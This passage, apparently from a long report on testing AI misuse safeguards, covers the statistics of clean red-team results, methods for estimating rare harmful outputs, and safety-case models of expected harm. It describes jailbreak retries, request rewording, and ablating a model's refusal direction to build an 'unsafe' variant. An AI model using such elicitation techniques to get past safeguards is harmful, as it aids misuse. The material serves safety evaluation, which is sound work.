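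False alarms also accumulate over retries. A judge that has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, independently each time, has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such errors especially inflate the measured success of attacks that generate many answers and keep the most harmful-looking one. Testers should check by hand the successes that appear only after many attempts.

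### How far a clean test should change a reader's mind

Kaur's July 2026 paper argues against both developers who treat a clean test as proof of safety and critics who consider such tests nearly worthless. It compares the hypothesis that the failure rate is some unacceptable figure with the hypothesis that it is half that figure. The strength of the evidence from a clean test is the ratio of the probabilities of that result under the two hypotheses.

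With 520 independent prompts, a clean result is about 14 times more likely if the failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%. That is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times more likely if the rate is 0.05% than if it is 0.1%, which is hardly evidence at all. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts it takes to shift the odds towards the lower rate by a given factor:

| Shift in the odds | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
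|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, needs the bottom row. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the practical limit and concludes that fixed sets of prompts cannot provide even a twofold shift for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur acknowledges that it is unknown whether any weapons risk is that rare.

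These numbers depend on setting the acceptable rate at half. If it were set close to zero instead, the required number of prompts would fall by about half, but testing for the rarest failures would still take far more than any public test set contains.

Showing that a fix improved a system is harder than bounding its failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each version. Across the eight test sets, the chance of detecting that fall ranged from 15% to 59%.

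Skilled red teams can provide much stronger evidence with fewer trials. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative figures, that a team would break a dangerous system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts provide at a failure rate of 0.1%. A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes 100 attempts, because an expert who adapts each attempt to the last isn't making independent attempts.

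The calculation also requires knowing how often the team breaks a dangerous system, which testers can measure only on a system known to be vulnerable. The unrepaired version is an obvious choice when testing a fix. If a new team cannot break that version either, its failure to break the repaired one proves little.

Kaur also recommends that developers register their test plans and pass criteria in advance, that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret, and that outside evaluators check whether a test could support the claim based on it.

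### What a test report has to contain

A reader can compute a meaningful bound only if the report states:

- the exact number of independent trials and of failures, with a clear statement of whether a trial is a prompt, an answer or a whole campaign;
- how many distinct techniques the prompts came from, and how many prompts used each;
- how often the testers tried each prompt, and the result of every attempt;
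- the judging rule, and how many known harmful answers the judge caught;
- where the attacks came from, and whether the developer used any of them to build or adjust the fix.

Calculating an upper bound on the failure rate requires the number of attempts as well as the percentage blocked. A system that blocks 99.5% of attempts may have let through one of 200 or ten of 2,000. If the attempts are independent, the upper bound is above 2% in the first case and below 0.9% in the second. For the same reason, readers can't calculate a bound from Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the Amazon technique.

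Even an exact count of failures can mislead if it counts prompts instead of answers. Kaur cites the documentation for Claude 2, a 2023 model, in which Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful behaviour on four prompts. That puts the failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. The rate per answer matters more for what users receive, but it can't be calculated because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

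In nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none with enough information to correct for related prompts. Developers already have most of these numbers when a test ends, so the main extra cost is paying people to check the judge.

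## Estimating failures too rare to see in testing

Suppose a repaired model still fails on one request in ten million. A test of 10,000 prompts has only a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, but a billion requests like those in the test would produce about 100. Language models process billions of requests a day. Most are innocent, but over its lifetime a popular model may receive enough dangerous ones for very rare failures to matter.

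Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten million by direct testing takes about 30 million independent attempts without a failure, so several groups of researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur from much smaller tests.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

A failure rate of one in ten million could mean that one oddly worded prompt in ten million causes the failure every time, or that every ordinary prompt causes it once in ten million attempts.

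A harmful answer can be rare because few prompts produce it, or because every prompt produces it only rarely. In the first case, an attacker who discovers a prompt that always works can reuse it and publish it. In the second, anyone can get the answer, but only by asking millions of times, which the developer may notice. Testers need to try many different prompts to find rare prompts, and sample many answers to the same prompt to find rare answers.

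### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small sample of prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a large collection is to elicit a harmful response. If a model refuses 1,000 prompts, an ordinary test records 1,000 identical passes, although one prompt may have a one-in-fifty chance of working and another a one-in-a-billion chance. The paper's method instead extrapolates from the largest of these probabilities using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

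The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts and measure the elicitation probability, p, of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S, the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: ln S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set S to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

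The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. The forecast score therefore rises by the same amount each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6 (one in a million), and the worst prompt has a probability of 10^−4 (one in 10,000). On a line through those two points, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a third. The forecast is 10^−2.67, or about one in 460, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.78, or about one in 60, for the worst of 100,000. A developer that saw no harmful answers in its test would learn that a large enough collection probably contains a prompt that works within a few dozen tries.

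Measuring a probability of one in a million by sampling would take millions of answers. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by choosing one harmful sentence for each topic and calculating its exact probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. This is fast, but it leaves out the chance that the model gives the same information in different words.

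The researchers had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of those models from before safety training. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 or more. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so that typical prompts determined the forecast for the worst ones. They measured errors in powers of ten, which the table converts into factors.

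| Quantity forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Factor of about 50 | Factor of about 240 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | Factor of about 6 | Factor of about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer overall | Factor of about 19 | Factor of about 330 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but an average error of a factor of 50 is large. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the main comparison of forecasts for the worst prompt, 72% were that close, so some of the others must have missed by far more to produce such a high average. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates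 because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The table's last row covers what happens when a model answers each of n prompts once. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If someone tries 100,000 prompts that each work one time in 10,000, the chance that at least one works is above 99.99%, even though none works reliably. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data, so a developer that looks only for reliable jailbreaks can underestimate the total risk.

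In a more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When no prompt in the small test produced harmful answers more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. Forecasting was easier here because many prompts occasionally produced harmful answers, and the larger set was at most 100 times the size of the small one.

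The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, while going from 10,000 prompts to a billion requires a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to continue that far, but checking this would take millions or billions of prompts. The forecast also depends on only ten measurements, so an unlucky sample can distort the line's slope.

The most serious limitation for a developer testing a fix is that the forecast only holds if the small test and the later use draw on the same kind of prompts. Real attackers learn from refusals and change method, but the simulated ones didn't. A forecast from prompts that all use one technique therefore predicts how well more prompts using that technique would work, but not how well a new technique would.

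Other researchers have started to adapt the method. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies it to AI agents and trains them so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, the paper splits each set of tasks at random into a small group for making the forecast and a large group for checking it.

### Harmful answers to ordinary prompts

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of retries on a much larger scale than earlier studies. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small open-weight models. They first collected one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. They then collected 10,000 answers to each request, with the model choosing each word at random according to its probability.

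| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with a harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model that nearly always opens with a refusal still gives some probability to other openings, and if it produces one of those, it may go on to answer the question. Sampling more answers per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with only a few answers per request, but to more requests after about 1,000 answers each.

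An automated judge classified answers as harmful or not, so false alarms could have accumulated across 10,000 answers. But even if every request flagged for Olmo was a mistake, and the mistakes were spread evenly, the judge's error rate would be only about one in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms would explain fewer than half of the requests flagged for Llama-3.1-8B, though the judge may be less accurate on some models' answers than on others.

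### Importance sampling

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events. They drew answers from an altered, unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, then corrected for how much more common they had become. If the original model gives answer x with probability p(x), and the unsafe version gives it with probability q(x), the estimate from k answers is:

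(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p(x)/q(x) is the correction factor.

Suppose the original model responds to a plain request with the mustard recipe ten times in 100,000: six times as a list of steps and four times as a story. The unsafe version gives the list in 30% of its answers and the story in 20%. The correction factor is 0.0002 for both the list (0.00006/0.3) and the story (0.00004/0.2). About 50 of every 100 answers from the unsafe version will contain the recipe. Counting each of those as 0.0002 gives a total of 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate of ten in 100,000. A sample of 100 answers from the original model would have only a 1% chance of containing the recipe.

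The method becomes unreliable if the unsafe version rarely gives some kinds of harmful answer. Suppose it gives the list in 49.9% of answers and the story in only 0.1%. About nine in ten samples of 100 answers will contain no story, and these will give an estimate of about six in 100,000, which is 40% too low. When one story appears, its correction factor of 0.04 raises the estimate to about 46 in 100,000, more than four times the true rate. The estimates are right on average, but each one is far from the true rate.

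To build the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gave them a direction associated with refusing, and removing part of the model's activity along that direction made it refuse less often. They then brought the unsafe version closer to the original by blending the two models' word probabilities and by having the unsafe version write only the opening of an answer before the original took over. Both changes help keep the correction factors even. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

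With this method, 500 to 1,000 answers gave about the same estimates as 10,000 answers from ordinary sampling. The comparison covered only requests for which ordinary sampling had found at least one harmful answer, so it supports estimates down to about one in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated the probability of a harmful answer at five in a trillion, but 10,000 ordinary answers cannot confirm a number that small.

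The estimate for that request also depends heavily on its wording. Another AI model reworded each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the worst rewording of this one raised the estimated probability to about one in 700. The researchers then tested rewordings by ordinary sampling, with 100 answers per request. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original requests produced a harmful answer, compared with 61% of their worst rewordings. For a developer testing a fix, even a very precise estimate for the reported prompt is a poor guide to how the model will respond when someone else words the request differently.

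Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among new prompts. If F is the share of tested prompts whose probability is at or below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the limit is 1 − F^n. For example, if 99% of prompts are at or below the limit, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts exceeds it is 63%. The predictions were accurate, but the new prompts were rewordings drawn at random from the same collection, so most of the underlying requests had already appeared in the test. The formula also assigns zero probability to a new prompt being worse than the worst tested one. Combining these estimates with the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues would allow for worse prompts.

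Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but outside testers usually don't. The experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering, so they don't show how well the method works on long conversations or agent tasks.

### Guaranteed bounds for one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The true probability could be higher, so a safety claim needs an upper bound.

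A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the probabilities of the tokens leading to it. If three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, the model begins its answer that way one time in 1,000. If those tokens already amount to harmful content, every continuation also counts as harmful, and the total probability of a harmful answer is at least 0.1%. The researchers use the model's internal activity to guide a search for such branches, and add up the probabilities of those they find. If the guidance is poor, the search finds fewer harmful branches, which lowers the total but cannot push it above the true probability.

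The lower bound therefore needs no confidence level. It is certain if the judge correctly identifies harmful text and the model runs with the same settings as in the test. For upper bounds, Nazeri and colleagues use ordinary sampling and the standard Clopper–Pearson formula at 95% confidence. When sampling found no harmful answer, these upper bounds ranged from about 4% to 28%.

The two bounds are far apart. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B, the lower bound was about four in ten million and the upper bound about 5%. For a request to Phi-4, they were about three in 100 trillion and 28%. The gap is partly due to each test having a budget of only 1,000 tokens. An upper bound of 28% corresponds to about eleven harmless answers, so a larger budget would lower it quickly at first. But lowering it to one in ten million would take more than 30 million harmless answers to that single prompt.

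The new lower bound can also be far below the true rate. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, nearly 9% of sampled answers were harmful. Ordinary sampling gave a lower bound of 2.4%, while the tree search gave about four in a billion. The tree search is useful mainly when harmful answers are so rare that sampling finds none and its lower bound is zero.

Most of the experiments also used word lists to decide which answers were harmful. For a question about robbing a bank, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word such as "gun" or "tunnel", even in a warning. The mathematical guarantee therefore applies to how often the model uses such words rather than how often it gives useful help.

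A lower bound can prove that a model fails a safety requirement. If a developer allows a harmful answer to a certain prompt at most one time in a million, and the lower bound is one in 100,000, the model has failed. But a falling lower bound doesn't prove that a fix worked, because the search may have found fewer of the harmful branches. An improvement is proven only if the upper bound after the fix is below the lower bound before it. With bounds this far apart, only a very large improvement to a badly flawed model would meet that condition.

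### Training the unsafe version

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling for much rarer events. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event, rather than altering the model's internal activity in one direction. In each of 300 rounds, they sample answers from the copy and adjust its weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's word probabilities. They strengthen the penalty when the correction factors become too uneven. After training, they freeze the copy and use it as the unsafe version.

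The training needs a signal that shows progress before the event has ever occurred. If the event is an AI agent gaining special permissions and then deleting important data, the signal could be the probability that the agent writes a delete command, which is necessary for the event and easier to measure. Yang and colleagues point out that the method of Angell and colleagues, by contrast, needs some harmful answers to choose its settings, and finding those answers may be the same problem the method is meant to solve.

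They tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most cases, the event was a chosen word appearing in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens. The events were harmless, but the researchers could calculate their true probabilities accurately, down to about one in a billion, so the study is a stronger check of accuracy at very low probabilities than the one by Angell and colleagues.

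For words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million in 50-token passages, about 1,100 samples from the trained copy were enough to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million samples for the same accuracy. Training each copy used another 38,400 samples, but the method still reduced total computation more than 800-fold on average. With only 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for the rarest words on GPT-2 were typically within a factor of about 15.

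The savings were much smaller for more complicated events, at best about elevenfold when three chosen words had to appear in any order. When the combination was common, training took so much computation that the method needed far more than ordinary sampling. Gemma-2 also needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 for comparable single words. These results matter for real misuse because today's models are far larger and a dangerous answer can take many more forms than three words in any order.

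The method can fail if, for example, training teaches the copy to give the mustard recipe only as a list. No sample will then contain the story version, and the estimate will be too low even though it looks stable and the correction factors look even. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot detect harmful answers that the copy never produces.

### Estimates without access to the weights

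*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method outsiders can use because it only requires sending prompts and reading the answers. RareTrap looks for rare prompts, which it generates from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, and scores how severe each answer is. It then keeps the prompts with the most severe answers, generates variations on them and repeats the process.

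The method estimates the probability by multiplying the shares of prompts that reach each stage. If it keeps the worst tenth twice, and 30% of the remaining prompts cross the final limit, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 answers to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give answers that are too long.

Length is easy to score by degrees, but a flat refusal gives little indication of how close the model came to helping. The prompts are also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

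### How the methods compare

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes forecasts of when failures may appear at scale from estimates of the probability of a single event. Guaranteed bounds are a third kind of result, which set limits that the true figure cannot fall outside.

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | Kind of result | Where it fails |
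|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | The worst prompt, or total risk, in a larger set of similar prompts | Answers alone, though word probabilities make it much cheaper | Forecast | Attackers change technique, or the ten worst prompts in the sample are unrepresentative |
| Importance sampling with an altered model (Angell and colleagues) | Chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt | Model weights | Estimate, checked down to about one in 10,000 | The judge makes mistakes, or the altered model neglects some harmful answers |
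| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Least possible chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt | Model weights | Guaranteed lower bound | It gives no upper bound, and can be millions of times too low |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Chance of a very rare event in answers to a given prompt | Model weights, and permission to train a copy | Estimate, checked down to about one in a billion for single words | No good training signal exists, or the copy misses some forms of the event |
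| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Share of artificial prompts that cause severe behaviour | Answers alone | Estimate | Severity is hard to grade, or real prompts differ from the artificial ones |

None of these methods gives a tight upper bound on rare failures. Extrapolation is the most useful for a developer worried about scale, and importance sampling could improve the measurements it uses. But every method requires someone to choose the prompts, or a way of generating them, in advance.

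### Before and after a fix

None of the five papers in the table compares a model before and after a fix. The closest published check concerns new models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took earlier conversations with OpenAI's models, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They counted undesired behaviour in the new replies to forecast how often it would occur after release. OpenAI explains that it can test the forecast by repeating the measurement on real conversations after release.

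According to an online summary of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of GPT-5.4 tested the method on behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a forecast based on deliberately difficult prompts. This is good evidence that realistic conversations can predict changes in fairly common behaviour. But the news site AlgeriaTech reports that the method cannot reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so a failure rate of one in ten million is far too low for it to detect reliably.

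A developer could apply the rare-event methods to a fix by testing the model before and after the change on the same held-out prompts. It could then forecast the worst case for each version and check the forecasts against a larger test. Such forecasts are often wrong by a factor of ten, so a predicted improvement smaller than that would be weak evidence that the fix worked, unless the errors in the two forecasts largely cancelled out. If the fix is further safety training, the model from before the fix might also serve as the unsafe version for importance sampling, provided it gives all the relevant kinds of harmful answer often enough.

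Classifiers are harder to study this way. A classifier that reads only the request and always gives the same result for it blocks some prompts completely and has no effect on the others. Every blocked prompt has an elicitation probability of zero, so the blocked prompts provide no basis for extrapolation. The developer might extrapolate from the classifier's internal scores instead, since these show how close each prompt came to getting through, but none of the five papers tested this.

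## Turning bypass rates into expected harm

The harm a repaired model could cause depends on how often it fails, how many people try to use it for an attack, how much its help improves their chances, and how much damage a successful attack does. Researchers have begun to combine these quantities into estimates of harm per year. Safeguard tests measure only the failure rate, and most of the other numbers come from expert judgment.

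### What residual risk measures

Residual risk is the expected or possible harm from misuse that remains when all of an AI system's safeguards are in place. A developer can state it as the probability of harm above a given size, or as an expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Some attacks would succeed without AI, so an estimate for one model normally counts only the harm that the model adds.

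Attack success rates, uplift and severity ratings each measure part of expected harm. An attack success rate is the share of test attempts that succeed, but real attackers can retry, so the share of attackers who eventually get through may be much higher. Uplift is the help a model gives to someone who has got past the safeguards, so it can be large even when the residual risk is small. A severity rating such as Anthropic's CJS level describes one bypass technique and doesn't measure how many people want to carry out an attack.

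The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) draws similar distinctions for biology. An evaluation may test an underlying model, a complete system, a set of safeguards, or the effect of AI access on what people can do. For example, a high score on a virology exam is a result about the underlying model and doesn't show that a beginner could use its answers in a laboratory.

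### The basic model

The simplest estimate multiplies four inputs:

expected extra harm per year = attempts per year × added chance of success from the model × share of attackers who get past the safeguards × harm per success

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people attempt an attack each year, that help from an unguarded model would raise each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and that safeguards keep 90% of them from getting that help. The model then adds 100 × 0.004 × 0.1 = 0.04 successes a year, or one every 25 years on average. Without safeguards, it would add 0.4 a year. If each success killed 1,000 people, the expected harm with safeguards would be 40 extra deaths a year, although most years would have no extra deaths. The chance of at least one extra success over ten years would be about 33%.

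The next table shows the expected extra deaths per year when each input is multiplied or divided by ten while the others stay fixed. The starting figure is 40.

| Input | Starting value | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 49 | 0 |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model | 0.5% | 0 | 490 |
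| Share of attackers who get past the safeguards | 10% | 4 | 400 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 4 | 400 |

The zeros are cases in which the attacker would do at least as well without the model. For most of the inputs, a tenfold change produces a tenfold change in the result, so the least certain input, which developers rarely test, adds the most uncertainty to the estimate.

Suppose a developer knows the share of attackers who get past its safeguards to within a factor of two, but knows the number of attempts, the added chance of success and the harm per success only to within a factor of ten each. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the final estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 57. Knowing the share of attackers who get past the safeguards exactly would reduce that only to about 54. Further red teaming may still lower the risk by finding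 weaknesses to repair, but it would make the estimate only slightly more precise.

Estimating how much a fix has reduced the risk is easier than estimating how large the risk is. If a fix halves the share of attackers who get through and leaves the other inputs unchanged, it halves the extra harm, however many attackers there are.

Multiplying averages can also understate the harm, because the attackers who get past the safeguards may be the most capable ones. Suppose ten of the 100 attackers are experts and 90 are novices, and the model raises an expert's chance of success by 2.2 percentage points and a novice's by 0.2 points. The average is still 0.4 points. But if the ten who get through are the experts, the model adds 0.22 successes a year instead of 0.04.

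### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is capable and argues that the safeguards keep attackers from benefiting. A developer whose model has already given dangerous help will usually need a control case.

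*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for a hypothetical developer with a hosted model. The developer has to show that its assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold, such as a certain number of deaths a year. The case covers one route to harm and one kind of attacker, a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

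The developer begins by measuring how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. Members of a red team try to get the requests answered, in any order and by any method. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. An answer scores between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).
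3. The developer adds time for account bans. It doesn't actually ban the testers, since that would slow the search for jailbreaks. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures by trying to get past the identity checks.
4. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate how long it takes to get any given number of answers.

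An uplift model then turns this effort into risk. It treats safeguards as a delay, which causes some attackers to give up before they succeed. If a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage per success, p(t) the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time that novices are willing to spend, then:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across novices who persist for different lengths of time. The developer calculates the risk with no assistant and with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

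To find p(t) for the safeguarded assistant, the developer starts with the curve for the unguarded one and moves each point to a later time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per week with the unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the weeks spent evading safeguards to get r answers. A novice who would reach a given chance of success after r/Q weeks without safeguards reaches it E(r) weeks later with them.

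For example, suppose 100 novices start an attempt each year. With an unguarded assistant, they need 20 weeks to reach a 2% chance of success, and 30 of them will work that long. Evading the safeguards takes another ten weeks, and only six will work for the full 30 weeks. With no assistant, they need 50 weeks, and only one will persist. Suppose also that anyone who stops early has no chance of success, and that working longer doesn't raise the chance above 2%. The expected successes per year are then 0.6 with the unguarded assistant, 0.12 with the safeguarded one and 0.02 with none. Compared with having no assistant, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.10 successes a year and the unguarded one adds 0.58, even though everyone who persists eventually gets the answers from either.

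The last part of the case covers the period after release. The red team keeps looking for weaknesses, and can search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets as a real attacker might. The developer uses the team's findings to update the risk estimate. If the estimate is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues checked that a month is short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In the simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. The month is a placeholder, and the simulation used example values.

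### Where the argument is weakest

The delay can disappear if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because every later request takes almost no extra time. AISI found such jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, although its testers had inside access. If a published jailbreak cut the evasion time in the example from ten weeks to a day, nearly all of the 30 novices would persist and the added risk would return to almost 0.58. The safety case would then depend on the developer noticing the jailbreak and responding within a month.

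Developers may not respond that fast. Moonshot was still investigating Mindgard's findings on October 1, more than two months after the first email. A developer that has released its model's weights can't restrict access. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their example.

Even a quick response is too slow for some attacks. Clymer and colleagues say that this kind of case is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few answers or can cause large-scale harm within days. It is also hard in areas with many routes to harm, such as cybersecurity, because no set of requests represents them all. They suggest testing requests that are especially close to harmless uses, reasoning that an attacker who can't get those answered probably can't get the others answered either.

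In the uplift model, the number of attempts is also fixed, and AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But a capable assistant might encourage attempts by people who would otherwise have thought an attack beyond them. If the safeguarded assistant doubled the number of attempts in the example, it would add 0.22 successes a year instead of 0.10. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. Here that would mean assuming more attempts than the developers expect.

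The case opens by claiming that helping novices along the chosen route is the only way the assistant could raise risk above the threshold. Unless that is true, the case does not cover skilled attackers. The evidence offered for the claim is experts' assessment of tests of the model's capabilities. Expert assessment is also the basis for the choice of requests and for almost every number in the uplift model except the evasion time. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that choosing cautious values for every parameter could make developers "cry wolf" and burden them for little benefit.

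### Getting numbers from experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get estimates from specialists when there are too few past events to calculate them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. Most company safety policies set thresholds for what a model can do, but the researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, want thresholds for the harm that might result. They cite aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

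Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the range of possible attacks.
2. Divide each scenario into parts that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of completing each stage, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate each part for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on a benchmark.
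5. Ask experts how each part of the scenario would change as the score rises.
6. Combine the answers into a range of possible harm.

In the fifth step, the experts answer separately, discuss their disagreements and then answer again. This is a form of the Delphi method, which aims to let people learn from one another without the most confident person deciding the result. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from those ranges many times and calculates the harm for each combination. The result might be a 90% chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion if a model scores above a certain level.

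*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm in seven of them. All four parts of the scenarios contributed, so AI appeared to increase the number of attacks as well as their quality. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI system that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks used.

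Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers used language models playing the role of experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the models' estimate of total risk was lower and less uncertain than the human experts'. If the human experts were closer to the truth, the estimates for the other eight scenarios may be too low and their ranges too narrow.

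The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. Safeguard tests don't measure those quantities either. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the estimates so that other specialists could find the ones they disagree with, which is difficult when a company says only that a risk is "significant".

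### From biology tests to epidemics

Righetti (2025), in the GovAI research report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes a similar estimate for one biological threat, an individual or very small group that makes a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti considers what it would mean if an AI system passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, the system would have to raise by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, a panel of experts would have to judge the attack plans that the system helped to write as satisfactory.

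The model has six inputs, which Righetti estimated from past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. Four of the inputs have separate values for people with different training. The table leaves out the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped, which is the same in both columns.

| Estimate | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
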